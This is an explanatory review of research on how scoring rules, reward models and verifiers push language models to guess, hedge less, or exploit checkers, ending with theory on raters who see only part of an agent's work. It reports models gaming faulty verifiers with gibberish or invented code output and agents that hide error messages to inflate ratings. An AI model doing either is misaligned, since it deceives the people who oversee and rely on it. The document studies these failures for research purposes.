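The argument starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Spelling follows patterns a model can learn, but nothing about a person predicts their birthday. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. The proof assumes the model's probabilities roughly match how often things occur in the text, which pretraining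 encourages.

Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but the usual scoring discourages declining because it gives one point for a correct answer and zero for either a wrong answer or an abstention. If the model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average, so it scores higher on average than abstaining whenever p is above zero. A random guess at someone's birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point, and a blind guess on a four-option multiple-choice question earns an average of a quarter of a point.

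Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. "I don't know" still earns 0. An answer then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. Take a model that is 30% sure. Under the usual rule, guessing earns 0.3. If t is 0.75, an error costs 3 points and guessing earns 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2.) If an error really does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, abstaining is the better choice by 1.8 points, and the usual score ranks it below guessing.

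Giving points for abstention also discourages low-confidence guesses. The prompts in *I-CALM* (2026) offer 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". At confidence p, answering earns an expected 2p − 1 points, so it scores more than abstaining only when p is above 70%.

Some exams for people have long deducted points for wrong answers, including India's engineering entrance exam, the JEE, and formerly the American SAT. Researchers have also built separate hallucination tests with such penalties. Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks to adopt the penalties and state them in the question, so that a model can adjust to them as a student does.

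### Two models on SimpleQA

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post accompanying the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, its collection of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two columns below apply the penalties for t = 0.5 and t = 0.75 to the published percentages.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Points per 100 questions if an error costs 1 | If an error costs 3 |
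|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 | −201 |

o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than the other model, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Any substantial penalty for wrong answers reverses the order, and under such a penalty both models would have scored higher by declining every question.

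Kalai and three colleagues, two of them then at OpenAI, reran the comparison with GPT-5-mini in a revised version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). This time they told both models that only right answers counted, so they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, overtaking o4-mini's 20.2%, so its first score had understated its ability, though not by much. The questions it had previously declined and now answered made up about 62% of the test, but they added only about 6 points of accuracy. Fewer than one in ten of these extra answers was right, so declining had been the better choice for anyone who considers a wrong answer more than about a tenth as bad as a right answer is good.

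Accuracy alone is a reasonable score for measuring how many facts a model can produce, as long as the model is told to guess. SimpleQA had a different purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal as many correct answers with as few incorrect ones as possible, and the benchmark has a separate category for questions not attempted. Reporting accuracy alone, as developers often do, leaves out that category.

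### How leading benchmarks score "I don't know"

In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards, including SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, in which language models grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 5 or 6 for a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations, and 3 or 4 for one that doesn't meaningfully help the user. "I don't know" may well get the lower score, so an invented answer can score higher even there.

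The ten benchmarks are a small sample, but they are prominent. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds the same gap in four other well-known tests, including GSM8K, a collection of school math problems.

### Raters, reward models and judges

A correct answer can also express doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined human preference data used in RLHF and found that raters were biased against uncertain language. A reward model trained on such data can learn the same bias.

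In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of stated confidence on reward models by attaching random confidence scores to two copies of the same answer, from 7 to 10 on one and from 0 to 3 on the other. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, whether the answer was good or bad. In a related test, language models used less of the confidence scale after RLHF than before it, mostly stating high confidence in their answers.

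A model that is sure and right should say so, but the reward model preferred confidence whether or not the answer was good. Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on answers that raters chose and low confidence on those they rejected. The other scores the answer without its stated confidence and compares that score with a running average. High confidence then raises the reward for an above-average answer and lowers it for a below-average one. Both methods brought stated confidence closer to actual accuracy without making the models less accurate overall. However, neither uses a record of which answers are true, so the first depends on the raters' choices and the second on the reward model's scores.

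The problem persisted in 2026. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that all the reward models tested tended to prefer direct wrong answers, and that their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer expressed uncertainty. Correcting the models' internal representations reduced the bias significantly.

Even judges with an answer key can mark down hedged answers. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five judges on answers with and without added phrases such as "I'm not sure". The table gives the results for 844 correct answers written by GPT-4.

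| Judge | Accepted without a hedge | Accepted with a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |

The effect varies a lot. GPT-4-turbo became slightly more lenient, and GPT-4o's 19-point drop shrank to under 7 on answers from another chatbot. Some hedges were also strong, including one that began "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a judge might mistake for a refusal. Hedging barely affected human graders' accuracy. With the answer key, they were right 87.3% of the time about plain answers and 87.0% about hedged ones. This is consistent with the bias in the preference data, because raters there choose the reply they like better and may have no key to check it against.

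The penalty for hedging can be large enough to reverse a ranking. When Llama-3-70B compared replies from GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo without an answer key, it preferred GPT-4o's 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's replies, that share fell to 22.8%.

### Declining too often

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 6,000 questions from fields such as law, health and software. It gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and reports the total on a scale from −100 to 100. A model that always abstained would never hallucinate, but it would be useless. It would still have scored 0 and ranked fourth of the 36 models tested. Even the most cautious of those models attempted 42% of the questions.

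A low hallucination rate can mislead for the same reason. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard defines the rate as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, but it is a tiny model that presumably declined most of the questions.

The right amount of caution depends on the user. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of an elevator. A confidence threshold of 75% would be too strict for someone who can check a suggestion in seconds. A benchmark that doesn't state its threshold may penalize a model for using a different one. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests systems that answer from a collection of documents, and deducts 4 points for an error, so a system should answer only if it is at least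 80% confident. The systems aren't told this, and one that answers at 70% confidence loses points on average, even though some users would have wanted the answer. Kalai and colleagues concede that hidden rules are more realistic in one respect, because people rarely state a threshold when they ask a question.

### Models that don't know when to stop

A scoring rule can reward a model for answering only when it is more than 75% confident, but the model also has to be *calibrated*, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy. A calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which trains models with a rescaled version of the threshold rule, notes that the rule gives a model an incentive to abstain when it is unsure, but not the knowledge of how likely it is to be right.

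Telling models the penalty for a wrong answer may not be enough to make them abstain when they are unsure. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models the penalty for an error, which went up to 100 points, and asked how confident they were. The models still answered almost every question, and telling them to use their own confidence to decide whether to answer made little difference. Wang and colleagues then discarded any answer whose stated confidence was too low for the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models.

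All ten models still scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. At a penalty of 10, the filter keeps only answers with a stated confidence of at least 91%, so the models must often have been wrong even when their stated confidence was that high. Their stated confidence was useful for ranking answers but much too high.

In the *Nature* study, Kalai and colleagues stated the rule, and four larger models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) did abstain more as the threshold rose. The difference may be due to the models, the easier-to-recall facts in SimpleQA, or the wording, which mostly offered credit for abstaining instead of a penalty. All four models still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9.

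The same study tested a simple remedy in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Without a stated rule, this lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With a penalty of 1 per error, it raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.28. The other three models showed the same pattern.

Penalties also increase the effect of mistakes in the answer key. Suppose a system knows every answer but one key in ten is wrong. Under the usual rule, it averages 0.9 points per question. With t at 0.9, it loses 9 points for each correct answer marked wrong, so it averages 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, the same as if it had declined every question. Humanity's Last Exam has many defective questions, so some of the apparent overconfidence there may come from errors in the key. A benchmark therefore needs a more reliable key before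 it adopts a high threshold.

### What benchmarks with penalties have changed

AA-Omniscience, released in November 2025, is the most visible benchmark that deducts points for errors. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis later added it to version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index, a widely followed ranking, and dropped MMLU-Pro, one of the nine benchmarks that gave no credit for abstaining. Anthropic has reported a "net score" that also deducts one point per error. Companies also advertise hallucination rates. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that early versions of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave a rate of 4.2%, and that the post gave 2% a few hours later. OpenAI said it had made fixes so the figures would reflect its best estimate of the available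 model's performance.

The penalty for wrong answers changes which model ranks first. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 is the most accurate model, with 68% of answers right, but Gemini 4 Carbon leads on net score, 54 to 46. The published figures imply that Fable answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, while Carbon got roughly 59% right and about 5% wrong. Carbon is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, and Fable is better if it does less.

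Scores have risen sharply since the first release, when the best model scored 4.8 and only three models scored above zero. The new version is also harder, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. But the highest accuracy rose from 39% to 68% over the same period, so much of the improvement comes from models knowing more. The higher scores therefore don't show that the penalty made models more willing to admit uncertainty.

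*The Missing "I Don't Know"* argues that a new scoring rule affects training only if developers also train on the benchmark. Kalai and colleagues reply, in effect, that developers choose data, designs and training methods by their scores, so a rule can shape a model without being used in training. That is plausible, but this influence is hard to separate from everything else that changes between two models. The link is more direct in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a verifier that gives zero to both errors and abstentions gives the model an incentive to guess during training.

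## What happens when a model is trained on wrongly rejected answers

A false rejection only lowers a score on a benchmark, but in training it also changes the model, because RLVR makes the model less likely to repeat answers the verifier rejected. How much less likely depends on how the training method turns the verifier's verdicts into updates. A common method is *Group Relative Policy Optimization*, or GRPO.

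### From marks to updates

For each problem, the model writes several answers and the verifier marks each one 1 or 0. GRPO then compares each mark with the others for the same problem:

advantage = (mark − mean mark) / standard deviation of the marks.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The larger the advantage in either direction, the larger the change. If a share q of the answers pass, the mean mark is q and the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)).

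Suppose a model writes eight answers to a geometry problem and four are correct. The verifier rejects two of those four because they give the angle as 45° where the key has π/4. With correct marks, q and the standard deviation would both be 0.5. With the verifier's marks, q is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

| Answers | Advantage with true marks | Advantage with the verifier's marks |
|---|---|---|
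| 2 correct, in radians | +1 | +1.73 |
| 2 correct, in degrees | +1 | −0.58 |
| 4 wrong | −1 | −0.58 |

Training discourages correct answers in degrees exactly as strongly as wrong answers. Correct answers still average +0.58 and wrong ones −0.58, so the model does learn some geometry, but the gap has shrunk from 2 to about 1.15. If half of the wrong answers are also in degrees, training favors radians over degrees by the same 1.15, as strongly as it favors correct answers over wrong ones.

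If the verifier rejects all four correct answers, every answer gets a mark of 0 and an advantage of 0, so the model learns nothing from the problem. This is most likely on hard problems, where a single false rejection can remove the only success. A rare success that does pass has a large effect, because one accepted answer out of eight gets an advantage of +2.65.

### How often verifiers reject correct mathematics

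In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model answer more than 250,000 math problems four times each. A rule-based verifier, which uses fixed rules to compare the final answer with the key, marked about 226,000 properly formatted answers wrong. Two language models then rechecked each of these answers, and 38.5% passed both checks. The researchers read 200 of the answers that passed and found one mistake.

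The figure is a share of the rejected responses, although the paper's abstract gives it as a share of all the model's responses. Since the model wrote about a million answers, the verifier probably rejected roughly a tenth of the correct ones.

The most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the key, as when the model wrote "odd" and the key had "any odd number of participants". Next came formatting, such as a missing degree sign, and then notation, such as k < −5 for the interval (−∞, −5). A few of the rejections are defensible, such as those of 1.3% for 1.27% and 85.71 for 600/7, which a teacher who wanted exact values would also mark wrong.

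Verifiers still make such mistakes. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote reference answers without changing their meaning and ran them through four widely used verifiers, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. In two of the four, spaces and punctuation caused most of the wrong rejections, and adding a period at the end was often enough to cause one. Another verifier wrongly accepted 10,001 when the answer was 10,000. The percentages are not error rates for training, because models produce these variants less often than Xin's program did.

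Xu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on 5,000 hard problems. On average, the verifier wrongly rejected about 20% of the answers. Early in training, it found no correct answer for 50% of the problems, while language models checking the same answers found none for only 35%. So for about 15% of the problems, the model had nothing to learn from through GRPO, even though it had solved them at least once.

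Their remedy, also called TinyV, is a small language model that rechecks only the answers the rules reject. It adds about 6% to training time. Average accuracy on four tests rose from 51.8% to 54.5% for one model and from 57.2% to 60.0% for the other. For the first model, almost all of the gain came from a test of 250 questions that the researchers had chosen because the answers are hard to check. Accuracy rose by 10 points on that test and by an average of 0.2 points on the other three.

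Those three tests may understate the benefit. Xu and colleagues graded them with the same strict verifier they had used to train the comparison model, which had therefore already learned the notation the verifier accepts. But they had also picked training problems known to cause false rejections, so training on an ordinary set of problems would probably give a smaller gain.

### Random and systematic errors

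A verifier's error is *random* if the chance of a wrong mark depends only on whether the answer is correct. It is *systematic* if that chance also depends on another feature of the question or answer, such as the notation. A model can learn to avoid or trigger systematic errors, but not random ones.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how random verifier errors affect GRPO. Let J be 1 minus the share of correct answers the verifier rejects, minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. The average advantage of correct answers exceeds that of wrong ones by J divided by the standard deviation of the marks. In the geometry example, J is 0.5, and 0.5/0.43 gives the gap of about 1.15. If J is positive, the theory predicts the model will eventually become as accurate as it would with a perfect verifier. If J is zero, the model learns nothing, and if J is negative, it gets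 worse.

By the same equations, a verifier that sometimes rejects correct answers slows learning late in training. Cutting the model's share of wrong answers a hundredfold then takes about a hundred times as many steps, compared with about ten times as many if the verifier never rejects a correct answer.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model on short Python exercises and, for randomly chosen problems, reversed the test results of all the model's answers. A reversal flips the sign of every answer's advantage, so with 20% reversals the training signal still points in the right direction on average, but is 60% as strong. At rates up to 20%, the model's final score was within 1 percentage point of its score without reversals, although the margins of error allow losses of up to about 4 points. Plesner and colleagues say that these experiments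 don't represent a verifier's persistent blind spots. For example, a verifier that can't match 45° with π/4 will reject that correct answer every time.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, created such blind spots on purpose. Their task was adding and subtracting decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly. They added one type of error at a time to the program's marks and trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. The table gives the percentage of new problems that each model solved after training, as measured by the program without the added errors. Before training, the models solved 20.6% and 16.2%, respectively.

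| Error added to the verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects half of all correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers with a formula on its own line | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects correct answers without such a formula | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts any result within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
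| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Egashira and colleagues call the effect on training a *delay* if true accuracy rises more slowly but reaches a similar level, a *plateau* if it stops at a lower level, and a *collapse* if it falls. Systematic false rejections mostly caused delays. The models first stopped using the rejected format and then learned arithmetic as usual. OLMo did much better when the verifier rejected all its formulas on separate lines than when it rejected half of its correct answers at random, presumably because it could avoid the rejections by no longer writing such formulas. With the opposite format rule, however, OLMo finished 9 points below normal, and 500 steps are too few to tell whether it would have caught up.

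The plateaus and collapses came from false acceptances. A model that opens with "Certainly" can still do the sum, but once nearly every answer contains the word, nearly every mark is 1 and GRPO has almost no differences between marks to learn from. Rewarding "python" did more damage because the models began to write Python code and invent its output. One such answer gave −33.054 for the sum above, when the correct answer is 79.637.

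In the most extreme test of false rejection, the verifier rejected every correct answer that a language detector classified as English, which at first was nearly all of them. Qwen and OLMo both still learned the arithmetic, but after a longer delay. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that made the detector misclassify its answers.

### How serious are false rejections?

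Xu and colleagues write that false rejections "severely impair" training, while Egashira and colleagues found mostly delays. Part of the disagreement is about when to measure. Xu and colleagues compared training runs of equal length, and in such a comparison a delay looks like a lower final score. They also offer a proof that false rejections make a model improve less at each step, which again concerns speed. (The proof tacitly assumes that the gap in success rates between a run with correct marks and one with false rejections stays the same from one step to the next.)

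The two studies also differ in how easily a model can avoid rejection. In the arithmetic experiments, one change of habit was enough to pass the verifier on every problem, but no single habit would work for the math problems in *TinyV*. A model that learns to expand an answer like "odd" into a full phrase still can't know that the answer key has "any odd number of participants", and the next key may be a bare number. Some of these rejections therefore continue no matter how long training lasts.

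Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained a model on math problems twice, once with a rule-based verifier alone and once with a small language model rechecking the verifier's rejections for correct answers. The run with rechecking averaged 57.3% on six tests, compared with 55.0% for the run without it, and the gap didn't close with more training. Rechecking added 25.7% to training time.

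Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that the type of error matters more than its frequency. They argue that a delay can become a lasting loss if the training budget is fixed or if the method penalizes the model for moving far from its starting point. Even a consistent format error can lower a model's performance. In an experiment they cite by Cai and colleagues, a model trained with format-dependent false rejections scored 20.4, compared with 31.2 when the researchers corrected the updates for the verifier's error rate.

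The best estimate for mathematics is therefore a loss of a few points in accuracy, and less where a simple change of format is enough for the verifier to accept the answer. There is little evidence either way for the largest models. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and few models had more than 32 billion parameters.

### When adapting does harm

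Giving up a notation is harmless if another is just as clear, but switching to Chinese is a serious loss for an English speaker who wants to follow the working. Egashira and colleagues measured whether the sums were right, so Qwen's results showed little of this loss. OLMo's way around the rule raises a different concern, because training with a mistaken verifier taught it to fool a checker. This isn't reward hacking in the strict sense, since its answers were correct.

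Sometimes the model has no acceptable form to switch to. Egashira and colleagues point out that if a verifier rejects every answer in some subject, training on that subject can't improve the model. Rad and colleagues' theory has a related limit, since GRPO can't reinforce an answer that the model never produces. A coding task comes close to this when its hidden tests require a function name that the task doesn't state, because nearly every working solution fails.

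"I don't know" has the same problem if the verifier scores it zero in any wording. Suppose a model tries a question eight times without knowing the answer, and it abstains six times, guesses wrongly once and guesses correctly once. The lucky guess gets an advantage of +2.65, while each abstention gets −0.38, the same as the wrong guess. Training then shifts the model from abstaining to guessing.

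The damage is greatest when the verifier rejects a sound method and accepts a worse one. Suppose a coding agent can fix a type of bug in two ways. Method A always works, but the tests reject it because they were written for method B, which works half the time. In eight attempts, the agent uses each method four times. All four fixes by method A work but fail the tests, while two of the four by method B work and pass. The two that pass get +1.73 and the other six get −0.58, so the average is −0.58 for method A and +0.58 for method B. If training continues until the agent uses only method B, without improving at it, the agent's true success rate falls from 75% to 50%.

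This example shows that false rejections alone can make a model worse, because the verifier accepted no broken fixes. It accepted two of the six working ones, which makes J one third, so the formula for random errors would have predicted an improvement. But the formula assumes that all correct answers are equally likely to pass, and here the verifier's error depended on the method. In the arithmetic experiments, the models could calculate equally well in the formats that the verifier accepted, so there was no better method for false rejections to drive out.

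### Replacing strict verifiers with lenient ones

Huang and colleagues also tested more flexible verifiers, after first checking three rule-based ones on the answers of a strong reasoning model. At least 99% of the math answers that the rule-based verifiers accepted were correct, but on average these verifiers rejected 7% to 14% of correct math answers. They rejected 42% to 65% of correct answers to general science questions. One verifier rejected more correct answers from stronger models than from weaker ones, so the problem may grow as models improve.

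The small language model that rechecked rejections in the 57.3% run had no special training in judging answers. When Huang and colleagues gave it that training, it became more accurate on a fixed set of examples but worse as a source of reward. About 450 steps into training with this verifier, rewards rose sharply while true accuracy, as judged independently by GPT-4o, fell. The model being trained had learned to produce outputs that the verifier wrongly accepted, such as a single character like "{" or a long stretch of gibberish.

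The same thing happened with science questions. The model scored 36.4% on a science test before training, 41.4% after training with the strict rules, and 35.9% after training with the specially trained verifier. In this case, rejecting about half of the correct answers did less harm than using a verifier the model could fool.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of this. The researchers weakened an exact verifier in several ways and trained a model against each weakened verifier. With a lenient verifier, the model padded its answers until its reward reached 0.94, while its true score on 96 new cases fell from 0.73 to 0.67.

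A lenient verifier doesn't always have this effect. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes training on real coding tests that accept some wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi report that the faulty tests raised the model's training score by about 8 points but hardly changed its accuracy on new problems, and that wrong programs didn't pass more often over 800 steps. Perhaps the gaps in the tests differed too much between tasks for the model to learn a general way to exploit them.

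The design of the verifier matters too. Huang and colleagues tried xVerify, a model that gives its verdict without first writing out any reasoning. Its marks stayed within 0.004 of the independent judge's throughout training, and accuracy kept rising. TinyV also answers only "True" or "False", which may make it harder to fool, but Gupta and Joshi note that its false acceptance rate is unreported.

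Egashira and colleagues used their exact checker for only some training steps. Using it once every ten steps was enough to turn most plateaus into delays. Preventing the collapse caused by "python" required using it every second step. In most cases the models kept producing whatever the faulty verifier rewarded, but they learned to combine that output with correct arithmetic.

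## Human raters who see only part of what an AI did

People who rate an AI agent's work often see much less of it than a verifier in mathematics, which receives the whole answer it marks. An agent may read web pages, run commands and edit files before it reports back, but a user who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down has usually seen only the report. The rater has to guess the rest, and a wrong guess is an error about what the agent did, like that of the dispatcher who mistook a stop at a level crossing for a coffee break.

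*Partial observability* means that raters see only part of what an AI did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out mathematically what RLHF learns from ratings made under this condition. Earlier theory had assumed that raters see everything.

### The return as it looks to the rater

In their model, an agent passes through a sequence of states s, and the rewards along the way add up to a true return G(s). The rater doesn't see s, only an observation o, such as a log file. The rater's belief B(s | o) is the probability they give to s having happened, given that they saw o. The return as it looks to the rater is the average of the true returns, weighted by that belief:

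G_obs(o) = sum over all s of B(s | o) × G(s).

The rater in this model knows exactly what they want and can be wrong only about what happened. When they compare two observations, they choose according to the same formula that reward models use, with G_obs as the score. Ordinary RLHF treats those choices as if the rater had seen everything. It therefore learns G_obs instead of G and trains the agent to maximize how good its work looks to the rater.

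Lang and colleagues then define two errors. The *overestimation error* is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, and the *underestimation error* is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs. Each is zero if there is no excess. They average each error over everything that might result from a policy, which is an agent's rule for choosing actions.

### Paying to look good

One of their examples, slightly simplified, shows how training can punish a sound strategy. An agent has to install NumPy, a mathematics library for Python. A successful installation is worth 5 and skipping it is worth 0. By default the installer prints only errors, so the log is empty whether the agent installed NumPy successfully or never tried. A rater who thinks the two equally likely scores the empty log at 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5.

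Without explaining itself to the rater, the agent can still prove that it did the work by turning on verbose logging, which prints a long record of the installation. The rater would rather not read through that record, so this version is worth only 4.

| Installation | True return | Return as it looks to the rater | Underestimation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Verbose | 4 | 4 | 0 |

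Training picks the verbose installation. The underestimation error falls from 2.5 to 0, and the true return falls by 1. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*. A policy overjustifies relative to another if it has a lower average underestimation error and a lower true return. They compare it to a PhD student who has one hour a week with an advisor and spends all of it proving how much work they did. The advisor ends up better informed, but the student loses the time to plan next steps that a 15-minute summary would have left.

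The rater in this example isn't being unreasonable, because an empty log is weak evidence. A more suspicious rater can do more damage. In a second example, the agent decides whether to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its graphics chips. Success is worth 10, failure is worth −5, and a failure that the agent hides by suppressing error messages is worth −6. If the chance of success is only 10%, an attempt with errors left visible is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5 on average, so the agent should not try, which is worth 0. But suppose a rater who finds no message about CUDA is 90% sure that the agent tried, failed and hid the error. That rater scores the empty log at 0.9 × (−6) = −5.4. This is lower than the −3.5 for an attempt with visible errors, so training teaches the agent to try the installation and leave any errors visible, even though it will probably fail.

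A trusting rater causes the opposite problem. Suppose the chance of success is 50% and the rater assigns a 50% probability to a hidden failure when the log has no message about CUDA. An attempt with visible errors is worth 2.5, and the rater scores it correctly. Suppressing the errors lowers the true value to 2, but the rater now scores a failure at −3 instead of −6, so the policy appears to be worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 3 = 3.5, and training selects it. This is *deceptive inflation*, in which a policy has a higher average overestimation error than another and also looks better to the rater. It is a kind of false acceptance, whereas overjustification starts from a false rejection.

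In this example, no level of suspicion avoids both problems. If the rater's suspicion of a hidden failure is below 5/6, training selects the policy that hides errors, whether or not the installation is likely to work. If it is above 5/6, the agent stops hiding errors but also attempts installations that it shouldn't.

### Why one of the two must occur

Lang and colleagues prove that if ordinary RLHF produces a policy that is worse than the best one, and the two don't look equally good to the rater, the trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

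The proof uses the fact that, for any sequence, the overestimation error minus the underestimation error equals G_obs − G, and the same holds for the averages. The trained policy looks better than the best policy but has a lower true return, so its average G_obs − G must be larger. This requires a higher overestimation error, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower underestimation error, which is overjustification. In the NumPy example, G_obs − G rises from −2.5 for the silent installation to 0 for the verbose one.

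The theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation, that raters choose by the formula above, that developers have unlimited comparisons, and that training finds the policy with the highest learned reward. It places almost no restriction on what raters believe. Real people don't average over everything that might have happened, but Lang and colleagues consider the assumption that they do optimistic, and expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice. They also construct a case in which even a rater who chose ratings strategically couldn't steer training to the best action, because two different outcomes look identical.

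The two names imply motives that the definitions don't require. Suppose the NumPy installation works only half the time and a visible failure costs 1. A rater who sees an empty log and is 90% sure of a silent success scores it at 4.5. A silent installation risks a visible failure, so training teaches the agent to skip the installation and get the 4.5. By the definitions, that agent both inflates and overjustifies, even though it has done nothing to justify itself to the rater. A policy also isn't bad just because raters misjudge it. In other examples, raters overrate or underrate the best policy, and training still selects it.

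The rater's errors would average out to zero if the rater knew the agent's policy and how the environment works, and reasoned perfectly from both. A rater who knew that an agent always installs NumPy, and that the installation always works, would give an empty log the full 5 points. Lang and colleagues call these conditions unrealistic. The policy also keeps changing during training, so a rater's knowledge of it would soon be out of date.

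### Recovering what the rater wants

If developers know what the rater believes, they can treat each rating as a score for what the rater thought had happened. Suppose they know that the rater considered a silent success and a skipped installation equally likely, and scored the empty log at 2.5. If skipping is worth 0, a silent success must be worth 5. Developers can infer the value of skipping from other logs because the model assumes that a return is a sum of rewards for individual states. In the NumPy example, this is enough to recover all the true returns, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best.

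Even a perfect model of the rater's beliefs isn't always enough to work out what the rater values. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so a learner can infer only the average value of the two cases from the ratings. If the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely and scores the log at 10, both might be worth 10, or a success without suppression might be worth 0 and one with suppression 20. A learner that settled on the second answer would teach the agent to suppress errors. Lang and colleagues use the term *ambiguity* for the set of all changes to the returns that could come from different state rewards and that average to zero, under the rater's beliefs, for every possible observation. Collecting more ratings of the same kind can't reduce this ambiguity.

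They tested both forms of training on four versions of the installation tasks, with a simulated rater who followed their formula.

| Task and chance of success | Rater's belief on seeing no message | Best action | Learned by ordinary RLHF | Learned with the rater's beliefs modeled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Install with errors visible | Install with errors hidden | Install with errors hidden |
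| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Don't install | Install with errors visible | Don't install |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% silent success | Install silently | Don't install | Install silently |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% silent success | Install silently | Install verbosely | Install silently |

Ordinary RLHF missed the best action in all four cases. Modeling the rater's beliefs found it in three, but Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes, the CUDA installation with a 10% chance, to luck. The ratings leave the same ambiguity there as in the case that failed. When they varied the rater's beliefs and the penalties, the behavior learned by ordinary RLHF changed where the theory predicted, except in four settings of the NumPy task. The rater was a formula that satisfied the theory's assumptions, so these experiments confirm the mathematics but provide little evidence about how people rate.

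Developers will never know a rater's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that, where there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns, but how small depends on the case. Suppose the rater gives a silent success even odds and scores the empty log at 2.5. Developers who assume 45% would infer that a silent success is worth 2.5 / 0.45, or about 5.6, instead of the true 5, and would still rank it above the verbose one. Developers who assume 70% would get about 3.6 and wrongly prefer the verbose one. But if the rater gives a silent success only 5%, the empty log scores 0.25, and developers who assume 10% would infer a value of 2.5 instead of 5. The same error of five percentage points does far more harm here, because the score of a rater who thinks silent successes are very unlikely depends very little on what they are worth.

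### Modeling beliefs about features

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) assume that raters think in terms of features, such as whether code is valid or contains a security vulnerability, rather than assigning probabilities to every sequence of states in a computer, which nobody does. The value of an outcome is the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much the rater likes or dislikes it. The rating is the same sum, but over the features the rater believes are present.

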